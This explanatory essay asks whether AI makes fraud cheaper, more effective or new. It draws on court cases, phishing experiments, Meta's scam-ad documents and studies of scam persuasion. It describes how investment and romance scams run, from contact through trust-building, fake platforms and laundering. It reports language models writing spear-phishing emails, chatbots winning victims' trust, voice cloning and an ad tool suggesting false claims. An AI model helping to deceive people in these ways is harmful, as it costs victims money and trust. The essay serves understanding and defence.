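# Does AI make fraud more effective or merely cheaper?

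## What would it mean for AI to make fraud cheaper, more effective or new?

A scam is a fraud in which someone deceives a victim into handing over money, or access to money. Fake investments, fake romances, calls from people pretending to be from the bank and emails with false invoices are all scams. A thief who secretly copies a card at a cash machine commits fraud but not a scam, because the cardholder never agreed to anything. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, defines a scam in nearly the same way, as "being deceived into losing money". It leaves out identity theft, card skimming and fraudulent card charges unless the criminal personally tricked the victim.

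OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), which describes how criminals have used the company's chatbot ChatGPT, mentions swindles by letter and telegram in the nineteenth century, and later ones by phone and email. Scammers now also use artificial intelligence (AI) to write and translate messages, keep conversations going, and imitate voices and faces. People who study fraud disagree about how much difference AI makes. Some think it mainly lowers the cost of frauds that already worked. Others think it wins trust better than human scammers do, or makes new kinds of fraud possible. The disagreement is hard to settle because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on the risks of AI, reported incidents are rising but systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime remain scarce.

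Social engineering means deceiving people into acting against their own interest, without breaking into a machine. The US standards agency NIST lists several definitions in its glossary entry *social engineering*. The narrow ones cover only tricking someone into revealing information such as a password, while the broadest, which fits scams, also covers gaining a person's trust to commit fraud. Phishing is social engineering through messages whose sender "masquerades as a legitimate business or reputable person", in NIST's wording, to obtain money, passwords or clicks. Spear phishing is phishing written for one chosen target.

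A language model, the kind of program that runs ChatGPT, learns from enormous amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) points out that these models also learn the patterns of sympathetic talk. They can refer back to details from earlier in a conversation and keep up one persona, which is most of a patient scammer's work. A deepfake is synthetic video, image or audio that imitates a real person. Voice cloning is the audio form.

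### An investment scam, step by step

In January 2026 a US court sentenced a Chinese national, Jingliang Su, to 46 months in prison for helping to launder more than $36.9 million from a fake investment scheme. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Role in Crypto Scam Targeting Americans*, the scheme's operators worked from scam centres in Cambodia, and investigators identified 174 American victims. The laundered money averages about $212,000 per victim.

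Su's partners first contacted Americans through social media, phone calls, text messages and dating services. Such scams often open with a text from someone who pretends to have the wrong number, according to *Investment Fraud*, a guide from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Scammers also use this stage to screen targets. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders of scam operations, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. One recalled having to find out each target's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations, so that the team could decide whether the person was worth more time.

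Next the scammer builds trust, often over weeks or months. IC3 lists the usual methods: flattery, claims of a misfortune like the victim's own, selfies, and plans to meet that fall through at the last minute. A scam that builds affection in this way and then steers the victim into a fake investment is called romance-baiting (also "pig butchering"). Scammers choose their personas carefully. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that she had played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry, because most men would not ask many questions about it and she would not seem to be after their money.

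Extraction starts when the new friend brings up investing. Su's partners built websites that resembled real cryptocurrency trading platforms and persuaded victims to send money through them. Such a website can be cheap. A worker in a different operation had heard that a replica, with its source code, sold online for a little over $200. The victim sees a rising balance, and early on the scammers commonly allow a withdrawal, including profits, to make the platform seem legitimate. The victim then makes larger deposits. When the victim tries to withdraw everything, the scammers freeze the account and demand "taxes" or "fees" to release it. IC3 warns that victims often pay more at this point than they had deposited at any time before.

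The scammers still have to move the money to a place where they can spend it. This step is called the cash-out, and Su went to prison for his part in it. The money passed through US shell companies' bank accounts into a single account at Deltec Bank in the Bahamas. On instructions from Su and others, the bank converted it into Tether, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and sent it to a digital wallet in Cambodia, from which it reached the leaders of the scam centres. Other gangs collect cash in person. The FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026) describes how, when a bank refuses a suspicious transfer, the scammer sends a courier to the victim's home. The courier proves his connection to the scammer by showing a dollar bill with a serial number that the victim already has.

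OpenAI's investigators call the first three steps the ping (cold contact), the zing (stirring up emotion) and the sting (taking the money). A single email with a false invoice can do all three in one paragraph. Romance-baiting takes far more labour, most of it spent on conversation. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff worked on making contact and building trust. The other 13% handled extraction, management, laundering and technology.

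### The scammer's accounts

Whatever the scam, its finances fit on one line:

**profit = people contacted × conversion rate × average loss − costs**

The conversion rate is the share of people contacted who lose money. Multiplying the first three quantities gives victims' total losses. Costs are everything the operation spends. The cost per attempt is what the operation spends on labour, tools and fees to work on targets, divided by the number of targets.

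According to *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, a criminal who wants money needs an average gain above his average cost. The average has to include all the failed attempts, and the cost has to include finding victims and turning access into cash. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) calculates the expected return from a single target as the chance that the target pays off times the net gain, minus the chance that the target does not times the cost of trying. In his model, a criminal who has stolen a bank password but cannot move the money irreversibly has failed.

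Cash-out therefore counts as a cost of fraud. The Block's *Washington man gets 5 years for helping $100 million crypto money laundering* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Auyeung moved $97.1 million from investment scams and earned at least $4 million in commissions, or about 4% of the amount moved.

The identity also treats every dollar a victim loses as a dollar the scammer receives, which is not quite true when a bank recovers a transfer or the police freeze an account.

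### Three claims about AI

AI makes fraud *cheaper* if it lowers the cost per attempt, and *more effective* if it raises the conversion rate or the average loss per victim. It makes fraud *new* if it allows a fraud that nobody could carry out before, which gives the scammer an additional source of income.

An example with invented numbers shows why these distinctions matter. Suppose that before using AI, a scammer contacts 10,000 people at $1 each. One in a thousand falls for the scam and loses $2,000.

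| Invented example | People contacted | Conversion rate | Victims | Victims' total losses | Costs | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Costs fall by 90% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | $20,000 | $1,000 | $19,000 |
| Costs fall by 90%, and the scammer spends the old budget | 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $190,000 |
| Costs stay the same, conversion rate doubles | 10,000 | 0.2% | 20 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

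If costs fall by 90% and nothing else changes, the scammer's profit rises from $10,000 to $19,000, while ten victims still lose a total of $20,000. Total losses rise only if the scammer contacts more people, which the lower cost gives him a reason to do. If he spends his old budget of $10,000, he can reach 100,000 people and losses rise tenfold, although each recipient is no more likely to fall for the scam than before. By contrast, if the scam becomes more effective and the conversion rate doubles, losses double even if he sends no extra messages.

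So fraud that is "merely cheaper" can still do harm. In this example, the cheaper scam, once it expands, takes five times as much from victims as the more persuasive one. But the third row is based on the large assumption that the next 90,000 people are as easy to deceive as the first 10,000.

The 90% is also generous. A language model can do the writing, but the launderer still charges a commission that grows with the takings. At 4%, laundering $20,000 costs $800, most of the $1,000 that the second row allows for all expenses.

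### Cheaper or more effective than what?

In real measurements, whether AI makes fraud more effective or merely cheaper depends largely on what it is compared with. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers randomly divided 101 volunteers into groups and sent them phishing emails. An email written by human experts got 54% of its recipients to click on a link. The rate was also 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself, one for each recipient. The researchers estimated that an expert email took 30 minutes, while an AI email took one minute and cost about five cents in computing and other fees.

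They then estimated profits with a formula much like the identity above: the payoff, times the chance of a click, times the chance that a click leads to money, minus the cost of time and fees. For that second chance they had no good data on crime, so they borrowed a typical rate from legitimate marketing, 2.35%. On that assumption, a phisher who could otherwise earn an average US wage would be about $31 an hour worse off writing expert emails and about $66 an hour better off using AI. The click rate was the same in both cases, so the entire swing came from time. (Both figures are too rosy, as the researchers acknowledge, because they leave out the work of turning a click into money.)

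This looks like a case of "cheaper but not more effective", but most of AI's advantage in time disappears when the experts' half hour is divided among their recipients. They wrote a single email, about research jobs open to students from any field, and all 25 people in their group received it, so the work took little more than a minute per person. The researchers would reply that one email can suit 25 people at a university, but a large and mixed population would need many versions. That seems right, so the size of the saving depends on how varied the targets are.

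Another group in the experiment received an email adapted from ordinary spam, and 12% clicked. The AI emails were more than four times as effective. AI can therefore be described as both cheaper and more effective, depending on the comparison. It matched the experts in less time, and it far outperformed the kind of message that people get in bulk.

The second comparison matters because spear phishing used to be expensive. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* classes it among the attacks that do not scale, since someone has to research each target and the cost grows with the number of targets. Mass phishing scales well but persuades few people. If AI does the research for a few cents, a scammer who used to send everyone the same message can send each person a tailored one. His conversion rate goes up, even though no single message is better than what a skilled human could have written in half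 an hour. Making one technique cheaper can therefore make fraud as a whole more effective. Showing that AI itself is more effective requires comparing it with a competent human scammer who runs the same scam on the same kind of target.

"New" needs a similarly narrow definition, or it will overlap with the other two categories. A million individually researched letters would have been possible in 1990, but nobody would have paid for them. If AI makes them profitable, it has made fraud cheaper, even if the result looks unfamiliar. A fraud is new in the strict sense only if a scammer with plenty of money and staff could not have carried it out without AI. Most of the candidates involve deepfakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions executives who authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and people who sent smaller sums to impostors posing as a loved one. Whether such cases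 count as new depends on whether an ordinary impostor, with a forged email or a bad phone line, could have got the same money out of the same person.

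## What is the argument that AI mainly lowers the cost of fraud?

The case for "mainly cheaper" starts from how well fraud worked before AI. No single author sets it out in full. Investigators, criminologists and fraud practitioners have each defended parts of it, and the parts fit together like this:

1. Scammers already use nearly every channel that leads to a victim, from text messages to dating apps.
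2. Their persuasion techniques are old, scripted and tested.
3. AI replaces human labour within those scripts.
4. What limits fraud is reach, the supply of willing victims and cash-out, not the quality of the text.
5. So AI changes the cost of fraud far more than the harm it does.

("Willing" victims are people who will go along with the scammer's story, not people who want to lose money.)

The argument depends most on premise 4. If AI only reduces the labour a scam takes, a scammer could still spend the savings on running more scams, and harm would rise. Premise 4 rules this out because a bottleneck limits how much an operation can earn, however cheap the other steps become. Suppose a gang's money mules, the people whose bank accounts it uses, can move only $1 million a month. Then the gang earns at most $1 million a month, even if its messages cost nothing to write.

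The classic evidence that text quality does not limit scams is the email about a Nigerian fortune. Herley argued in 2012 that the email's absurdity helps the scammer because it drives away everyone but the most gullible, so the scammer wastes little time on people who would back out when asked to wire money. The security news site Dark Reading cites this argument when it asks whether generative AI will help scammers at all. If the story is implausible on purpose, making it more plausible would not help the scammer.

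### Who holds it, and in what form

OpenAI's investigators defend the first three premises. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that most of the scam activity the company disrupted added AI to existing methods, and that every scam operation it had banned that year used AI primarily for scale and efficiency. Michael Flossman, who leads the company's threat intelligence engineering, told reporters that it had seen "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" (Scripps News, *‘Evolution, not revolution’*). His colleague Ben Nimmo described "new tools to do the same old job", but added that evolution "moves fast" in AI.

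OpenAI has also offered some support for premise 4. In a dating scam that its investigators named Date Bait, targeted social media ads appear to have been a key driver of engagement, which suggests the scammers depended on reach as well as on what they wrote.

Neither Flossman nor Nimmo said the harm was small. A gang that runs the same scam ten times as often has gained no new capability, but it may have ten times as many victims. OpenAI also sees only part of what these gangs do. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), its own report, notes that the people it investigates may use different AI models at different points in their work, so a gang that asks ChatGPT only for translations may be doing something more ambitious elsewhere.

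Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, come closest to making the whole argument. From a study of underground forums, they conclude that AI has so far brought an "intensification and scaling" of the existing cybercrime business rather than a rupture, and their advice to policymakers is "don't panic". Two of their reasons do not depend on the forum posts. The first is that most cybercrime already runs on ready-made website templates, code and fraud scripts, so AI often competes with something that costs very little. The second is that criminal businesses stop growing for reasons that have little to do with technical skill. They borrow a model in which such a business first gets past the barriers to entry and finds a way to grow, then runs into bottlenecks and defenders, and finally reaches saturation as rivals compete for the same resources. They name administration,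 cashing out and managing customers as work that is hard to automate and keeps many of these businesses small.

This is weaker support for a claim about scams than it looks, because the paper's most confident conclusion is about hacking. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that open forums offer little direct insight into consumer and corporate fraud, where AI use seems to be confined to more professional gangs. They also say AI has been disruptive in running bots and in producing opening emails and "social frauds", an exception to their sceptical verdict that covers much of what this debate is about.

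Some practitioners have doubted that scammers need AI at all. Allen (2023), in *Is AI Really Supercharging the Fraud Economy?*, drew on her monitoring of fraudsters' channels on Telegram and the dark web. Many of the fraudsters saw no pressing reason to adopt personalised deepfakes because their current methods worked. She describes a scam in which a panicked "cousin" calls, sounding about the right age but distorted by a bad connection, and quickly switches to text messages. People fell for it, so an impostor can be convincing without a perfect copy of a voice. Allen also thought that advanced AI was too much work for most scammers, but this part of her argument is weaker now that the tools are much easier to use.

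### What the critics deny

Some critics think AI deceives better than people do. Wired's *AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (2026) makes this claim in its title, and the researchers in the article argue that chatbots could soon take over most of a scam, with a person stepping in only for the final stage. This view challenges premise 3, because a chatbot that wins more trust than the worker it replaces raises the conversion rate as well as saving the worker's wages.

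It also casts doubt on premise 4, because the number of people who will fall for a scam then depends on who is persuading them. Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, expected far more people to fall for a subtle, flexible chatbot than would believe a story about a Nigerian king.

Early evidence that AI makes fraud more persuasive was mixed. Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath (2024), in *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, sent phishing emails to 112 participants. Emails written by the model GPT-4 got 37% of recipients to click, compared with 74% for emails by human experts and 62% for GPT-4 emails that experts had edited. In the later experiment with 101 volunteers, AI had caught up with the experts, at least on clicks.

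Other critics say that AI makes new frauds possible. Swartz, Marwick and Larson (2025), in *Scam GPT*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, argue that generative AI makes scamming easier, faster and more accessible. They sort AI scams into those AI amplifies (such as phishing), those it makes easier for scammers to enter (such as romance-baiting) and those it newly enables. They count "virtual kidnapping", in which scammers use a cloned voice to convince someone that a relative is being held for ransom, among the new ones. Swartz told UVA Today that AI scams are both something new and an upgrade of common scams.

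If they are right, premises 1 and 2 are incomplete, because a daughter's own voice would give scammers a new way to reach her parents. A defender of the cost argument would cite Allen's "cousin" and ask how many of those parents would have believed a crying stranger on a bad line.

The primer's main example is also as much about lower costs as about novelty. Scammers took $750 from a man by pretending to have kidnapped his mother. Swartz and colleagues argue that such a scam would once have been complex and laborious, but automation and cheap voice cloning have made it profitable even for sums this small. On the strict definition of "new", the case is evidence that fraud has become cheaper.

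Some critics accept that AI mainly lowers the cost of fraud but deny that this is reassuring. On the finance writer Patrick McKenzie's podcast Complex Systems, the software engineer Manish Goregaokar describes a con aimed at programmers (*LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*). A plausible company invites the target to several job interviews and at some point asks them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The login page for signing it steals their email password. The attackers then read the target's email for months and strike when the target has the most money to lose. Goregaokar says the plan doesn't require a language model, but without one "it's just really expensive". He can therefore accept premises 1 to 3 in full, but he rejects the conclusion because a con that used to be worth running only against rich targets can now reach ordinary people.

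Schneier and Raghavan dispute premise 4. They argue that human-run scams were limited by the labour of persuading people to send money, not by the number who answered the first message, and that a language model can supply that labour. They predicted that one scammer with a laptop could run hundreds or thousands of scams in parallel, and called this "a change in both scope and scale".

A case from 2026 shows how hard it is to settle the question with examples. In *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier called the scope of one Cambodian operation "impressive". Its members used ChatGPT for scams involving fake romances, gold trading, gambling bonuses and fines demanded by fake police. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) notes that organised criminal groups rarely stick to one type of scam. The operation's breadth fits Schneier's forecast,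 but its scams all used old stories and still relied on a network of people to tell them.

### A channel in use is not a channel exhausted

Premise 1 is easy to accept but proves less than it seems to, because scammers can use a channel without exhausting it. They have exhausted it only if further attempts there would bring in no more money than they cost. Nearly everyone with an email address has received a phishing message, but very few people have received one that somebody spent an hour researching, and fewer still have been the target of a three-month courtship. *The Future of Phishing*, by the nonprofit CivAI, argues that most of the billions of people who open emails every day were not worth phishing because the effort outweighed the likely payoff.

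Herley's formula for the expected return from a single target shows how large the unused part of a channel can be. If p is the chance of success, G the net gain and C the cost of a failed attempt, the scammer breaks even when

**p = C / (G + C)**

To use invented numbers again, if a success brings in $2,000 and a failed conversation costs $200 in wages, the scammer needs at least a 9% chance of success to break even. If AI cuts the cost of a failed conversation to $20, a 1% chance is enough. Scammers could already phone or email the people whose chances fall between 1% and 9%, but the lower cost makes talking to them profitable.

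This also changes what we can conclude from the Nigerian email. The scammer uses an absurd story to filter out doubtful people because each conversation takes up his time. Schneier and Raghavan start from the same finding as the sceptics but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that once a chatbot does the talking, a reply from a doubtful person costs almost nothing to handle, so the scammer can drop the filter and write something believable. Herley's finding, which supports premise 4 when scammers have to do the talking themselves, therefore undermines it once chatbots can do it for them.

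Some fraud channels are close to exhausted. Sending one crude message to a million addresses cost very little before AI, so saving on the writing changes almost nothing. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users at the low end of romance fraud told each other that potential victims had grown warier and that some now preferred companion chatbots. Cheaper messages there may just mean more scammers competing for the same people. The cost argument is therefore strongest for bulk spam and weakest for scams that take weeks of conversation, where labour was the main expense.

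### From "cheaper" to "merely cheaper"

Lower costs leave victims' losses unchanged only if scammers do not respond by contacting more people, as the earlier table showed. Anyone who says AI makes fraud "merely" cheaper is assuming that they do not.

A fraud technique can become less persuasive and still do more damage if it also becomes much cheaper. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automating the whole phishing process cuts its cost by more than 95%, and a Lawfare article on research by Heiding's group puts the saving at up to 99% at scale. Suppose an automated email costs a twentieth as much as an expert's and gets half as many clicks, as GPT-4's emails did. Each click then costs a tenth as much as before, so a profit-seeking phisher will switch to the less persuasive email and send many more.

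The sceptic's best reply is that something other than labour already limits scammers, but premises 3 and 4 are in tension here. "Reach" includes the number of conversations a crew can keep going, and in the Myanmar operation described earlier, 87% of the staff worked on contact and trust. If AI replaces that labour, it loosens one of the limits premise 4 relies on. To save the argument, the sceptic has to define reach more narrowly, for example as the advertising budget, the phone numbers and the social media accounts that platforms have not yet banned.

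Such limits could keep the rise in fraud well below what the saving alone would suggest. The consultancy BCG forecasts that AI agents able to run scams from start to finish could cut costs by 90% or more, and that successful scams and fraud could double or more. A doubling is far short of the tenfold rise that the same saving produced in the earlier table. The forecast is a guess, not a measurement, but its lower figure is consistent with strong bottlenecks. Even so, "merely cheaper" would understate the effect of AI if fraud doubled.

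Of the limits in premise 4, the difficulty of cashing out holds up best against these objections. A more charming chatbot doesn't help get stolen money past a bank. As McKenzie explains on Complex Systems, banks can hinder criminals without catching every illegal transfer; it helps if they force the criminal to identify himself or an accomplice. Scammers respond by moving to gift cards and cryptocurrency, where the controls are looser. Repeated transfers can also weaken this limit. McKenzie points out that a product that can move $500 can move $50,000 if the scammer gets the victim to use it a hundred times, and he considers gift card companies very bad at noticing.

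## Which ways of reaching and persuading victims did scammers already use?

Swindlers were using the post long before the telephone was invented. In the Spanish Prisoner swindle, common in the nineteenth century, a stranger wrote that a rich man was in a foreign jail, and that whoever paid for his release would get a share of a hidden fortune. Victims who paid soon received another letter explaining why they had to pay again. Other swindlers used a story about the telegraph. They told victims that a friend in the telegraph office could hold back horse-racing results for a few minutes, long enough to bet on a horse that had already won, then took them to a betting shop where all the other customers were accomplices.

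The email about a Nigerian fortune is the Spanish Prisoner with a government official in place of the prisoner. *Understanding scam victims* (Stajano and Wilson, 2009) describes how the official offers a share of millions of dollars in dubious money, asks for an advance to cover expenses, and then keeps discovering new expenses. At the time, anyone with an email address typically received several of these a week. Email had made the letter almost free to send without changing its basic story.

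Scammers impersonated people in authority over the telephone. Stajano and Wilson retell a story from Kevin Mitnick, once the most wanted computer criminal in the United States, who called a state police office posing as a law enforcement officer and got a clerk to search the national crime database for him. Knowing the jargon, the procedures and the right phone numbers was enough to do this without special equipment.

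By 2009 scammers could also impersonate someone the victim knew, because some internet phone services let the sender of a text message choose which number it appeared to come from. For example, a scammer could send Mary a text that appeared to come from her husband Harry's number. Her phone would display Harry's name, and she might hand the car keys to a "mechanic" he had supposedly sent.

### Where victims meet scammers now

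The best recent evidence on how scammers reach victims is a survey of 5,173 US adults that Gallup ran with the Stop Scams Alliance in January and February 2026. Gallup recruits its panel mainly by calling randomly selected phone numbers rather than letting people volunteer, so the answers can represent all US adults. The survey also covers scams that victims never reported. The details of how scams unfolded come from only the 472 respondents who said that they or someone in their household had lost money to a scam in 2025. Each described the household's most costly scam. The margin of error for this group is ±5.2 percentage points. The funders include Meta, AT&T, JPMorganChase and the dating company Match Group, which all have a stake in where the blame for scams falls.

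No single channel dominated these scams: 17% began with a purchase on a website, 15% with a phone call, 12% with a social media post and 10% with a text message. The margin of error is wide enough that the order of the top three could easily be different.

In the largest group, the victim may have initiated contact. A woman who bought fraudulent airline tickets after an online search told Gallup, "I went looking for the scam." Scammers can reach such people without messaging them first, by posting an offer and waiting for them to find it.

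Scammers often switch channels once they have made contact. Half of the scams used two or more methods of communication. Phone calls, texts and emails each featured in almost half. Of the scams that involved a phone call, 70% also involved text messages. One young woman answered a job advert on LinkedIn, received an email, moved to text messages at the "employer's" request, and had a written interview on Microsoft Teams. Each move probably helped the scammer, since LinkedIn's moderators cannot see what happens on Teams.

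Mitnick would have recognized the roles that scammers played. They most often pretended to be tech support staff (19%), bank or credit union employees (15%), people in government, politics or law enforcement (14%), or financial advisers (13%). About a quarter of the scams involved paying a fee in advance, as in the Spanish Prisoner scam.

The survey about 2025 shows that scammers still found victims through the old channels and disguises. This supports the first premise of the cost argument, that scammers already use nearly every channel. But the survey cannot show what scammers did before language models, which were already in wide use by 2025.

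### Buying an audience

Scammers can pay a platform to find victims for them. On a search engine, advertisers bid on keywords, so a scammer can show an ad to people who have just searched for "cheap flights" or "airline refund" and are therefore about to spend money or anxious to get some back. Social media companies use what they know about each user to choose who sees an ad. Advertisers compete for each space in an automated auction, and the platform tries to show each ad to people likely to respond.

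The news agency Reuters reviewed internal documents from Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, that give the clearest view of this market. Its stories, which began in November 2025, are collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. According to the documents, users who click on a scam ad are likely to see more of them, because Meta's system treats the click as a sign of interest. This automates some of the screening that scam workers do by hand in their first conversations with a target.

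In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. That total includes ads for illegal casinos and prohibited medical products, though it is often quoted as Meta's income from scams alone. Counting only "higher risk" scam ads, which show clear signs of fraud, Meta's staff estimated that users saw 15 billion a day and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

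Dividing one by the other gives a price of about $1.30 per thousand showings. Reaching people was therefore already very cheap, but reaching someone who responds costs far more. To test Meta's controls, the Reuters journalist Jeff Horwitz placed ads in November 2025 that asked whether viewers wanted a 10% weekly return on their money, which compounds to more than 14,000% a year. He went through three advertising agencies, told them he wanted to break Meta's rules, and paid each $30 or less to sign up. He planned to spend about $300 on the ads themselves, which reached more than 20,000 users and drew more than three dozen inquiries. Each interested person therefore cost him roughly $10, and a real scammer would still have had to talk to them.

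Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said the 10% estimate was "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the company had since arrived at a lower number, but he declined to give it. He also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months, and that Meta had removed more than 134 million pieces of scam ad content so far in 2025. Fewer reports could mean fewer scams or fewer people reporting them. Meta's staff estimated in 2023 that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scam messages, which would discourage users from reporting scams.

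Enforcement can limit how many victims scammers reach through ads. A second Reuters story, in December 2025, described a Meta team that targeted banned ads from China. In the second half of 2024, these ads fell from 19% to 9% of Meta's Chinese advertising revenue. Meta then disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary. When Taiwan and Singapore required advertisers to prove their identity, scam ads immediately fell by up to 29% in Meta's tests, but Meta's system showed many of the blocked ads to users in other countries instead.

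Pressure on the company has grown since then. In March, Meta (2026) announced that it wanted advertisers with a verified identity to bring in 90% of its ad revenue by the end of the year, up from 70%. In September it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit over scam ads, arguing that its terms of service do not promise to keep users from ever seeing misleading content (MediaPost, *Meta Pushes Court To Toss Scam Ads Suit*, 2026). In October, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue, alleging that Meta's design and targeting tools helped fraudulent advertisers find the people most likely to respond (Rhode Island Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*). On 3 December the European Commission, citing millions of scam ads shown billions of times in the EU, preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed tactics such as AI-made endorsements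 by public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its global annual turnover. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million scam ads in the past year (ABC News, *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads*, 2026).

A scammer who writes his messages for nothing still has to pay for ads. If cheaper labour makes scams more profitable, rival scammers can also afford to bid more for the same ad space, and part of the saving goes to the platform. AI may still make each dollar spent on ads more effective. When Horwitz submitted his ads, Meta's software suggested ten AI-generated variants, with new pictures and text such as "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" It offered to run them all and shift his money to whichever worked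 best. He declined, partly because some of the new claims were false.

### Old tricks of persuasion

The second premise is that scammers persuade people with old, scripted and tested techniques. Stajano and Wilson's evidence comes from *The Real Hustle*, a BBC series whose presenters researched the most common scams in Britain and tried them on unsuspecting people in front of hidden cameras. Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles about how con artists exploit ordinary behaviour from several hundred of these scams.

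One of the scams, the Monte, has many of the elements of a modern investment fraud. An operator moves three cards around, and players bet on which is the queen. Most of the players are accomplices. One wins a quick profit, which makes the game look honest, and another may give the victim money to place a winning bet for her. The victim then plays with his own money and loses. An accomplice then secretly bends a corner of the winning card, and the victim sees a chance to win everything back. He bets heavily and loses, because the operator has moved the bend to another card.

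The fake trading platform described earlier follows the same sequence. The small withdrawal that scammers allow early on corresponds to the winning bet, and the "tax" that would release the victim's savings corresponds to the bent card. Both scams exploit the sunk cost effect, people's tendency to keep paying because of what they have already paid. Victor Lustig, a famous con artist of the early twentieth century, also used small early wins. He sold a machine that supposedly printed $100 bills. It produced one or two and then stopped, by which time he had a two-day head start.

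Posing as an authority figure works even without much of a disguise. In one episode Wilson, posing as a policeman, ordered a man who had just paid for a car to stay in his seat. The man sat there for over 20 minutes after the presenters had driven off with the car and his money. Stajano and Wilson explain that a stranger will find it hard to make someone do something unusual, but much easier to trigger an existing habit, such as obeying the police.

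Scams throughout the series also use affection. The presenter Jessica-Jane Clement befriends a barman before pretending to lose a ring in his pub, and charms a man in a café before introducing a supposedly winning lottery ticket. The lottery scam takes one afternoon on television, but real criminals usually spread it over days or weeks and add more proof at each meeting, much as romance-baiters do.

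The television series can show that a trick fools some people, but it is weak evidence of how often the trick works. In an episode about a fake recruitment agency, one woman refused to give any details that could harm her, because she worked with the police helping fraud victims. The producer cut her out over Wilson's protests.

Studies of real scam messages have found much the same techniques on a larger scale. *PsyScam* (2025) sorts them into nine types, six of which come from the principles of persuasion that the psychologist Robert Cialdini published in the 1980s. These include authority, liking, scarcity and consistency, which is people's wish to act in line with their past decisions. *Victim as a Service* (2025), which describes a system for drawing scammers into conversation, gives examples of scammers using consistency by reminding victims of promises they have already made. *The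 Human Vulnerabilities & Exploits (HVE) Framework* (2026) lists urgency, such as a 24-hour deadline to update an account, and grooming, a period in which the scammer builds trust and gets the victim used to financial risk.

Scammers' methods of persuasion vary with the story they tell. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) analysed 32,746 scam reports and divided them into 18 scenarios. Scammers tried to establish credibility in nearly all of them. Those who posed as officials relied on authority and fear, while those who posed as charities, friends or relatives appealed more to kindness and obligation. In a sample of 200 phishing emails, *Persuasion and Phishing* (2024) found appeals to authority in 116 and to scarcity in 68.

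These studies are better evidence that scammers' techniques are old than that they are tested, because they count how often scammers use a technique, not how often it succeeds. They may also make scams look more traditional than they are. Researchers who start from Cialdini's list will sort what they find under its headings, and might put a new technique under "liking" because no other heading fits. Still, Stajano and Wilson started from street cons and arrived at a similar list, which makes it less likely that the overlap is just a result of the researchers' method.

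But a scammer can use an old technique well or badly. A study that codes scam messages would label both clumsy and brilliant flattery as flattery. So premise 2 can be true even if AI flatters far better than people do.

### What AI could add to each channel

For each channel, the table compares what scammers did before language models became widely available at the end of 2022 with what AI could plausibly add. The last column lists possibilities, which scammers may not yet be using at scale.

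| Channel | Use before language models | What AI could add |
|---|---|---|
| Letters and telegrams | Spanish Prisoner letters, fake advance news of race results | Little, because postage and delivery still cost money |
| Email | Nigerian fortunes in bulk, messages posing as banks | Separate research and wording for each recipient |
| Phone calls | Callers posing as police, bosses or bank staff | Automated callers, copies of a particular person's voice |
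| Texts and direct messages | False sender names, mass messages from invented admirers | A patient reply to everyone who answers, in their own language |
| Social media and search ads | Fake brands, celebrities and investment offers | Many versions to test against each other, faked celebrity videos |
| Websites | Copies of banks, shops and trading platforms | Faster and cheaper copies, chatbots posing as customer service |

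### What scammers had not fully exploited

Scammers could reach millions of people, but they could not give each of them much attention. In 2022, according to the documents that Reuters reviewed, Meta discovered a network of at least 100,000 accounts posing as US soldiers in war zones. The accounts sent millions of messages a week in an attempt to charm users out of their money. That works out at no more than a few dozen messages a week from each account, enough to greet a few dozen strangers or to court one or two. ChatGPT only came out at the end of November that year, so language models probably had little to do with the network.

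Fake crowds took even more labour. A Monte gang needs several people to rob one player, because someone has to pose as the lucky winner and someone else as the fool who misses an easy bet. *Persuasion and Phishing* found too few appeals to the behaviour of other people in its 200 emails to draw any conclusions about them, which makes sense because a crowd is much harder to fake in a single email than in a group chat. In one fraud from which the FBI seized $214 million, Facebook and Instagram ads led users into WhatsApp groups run by people in China who posed as American investment advisers. To fill such a group with fake satisfied investors, scammers used to have to pay someone to write the messages. A language model could write for all of the fake investors, which would make fake crowds affordable in scams that could never have paid for a gang of actors.

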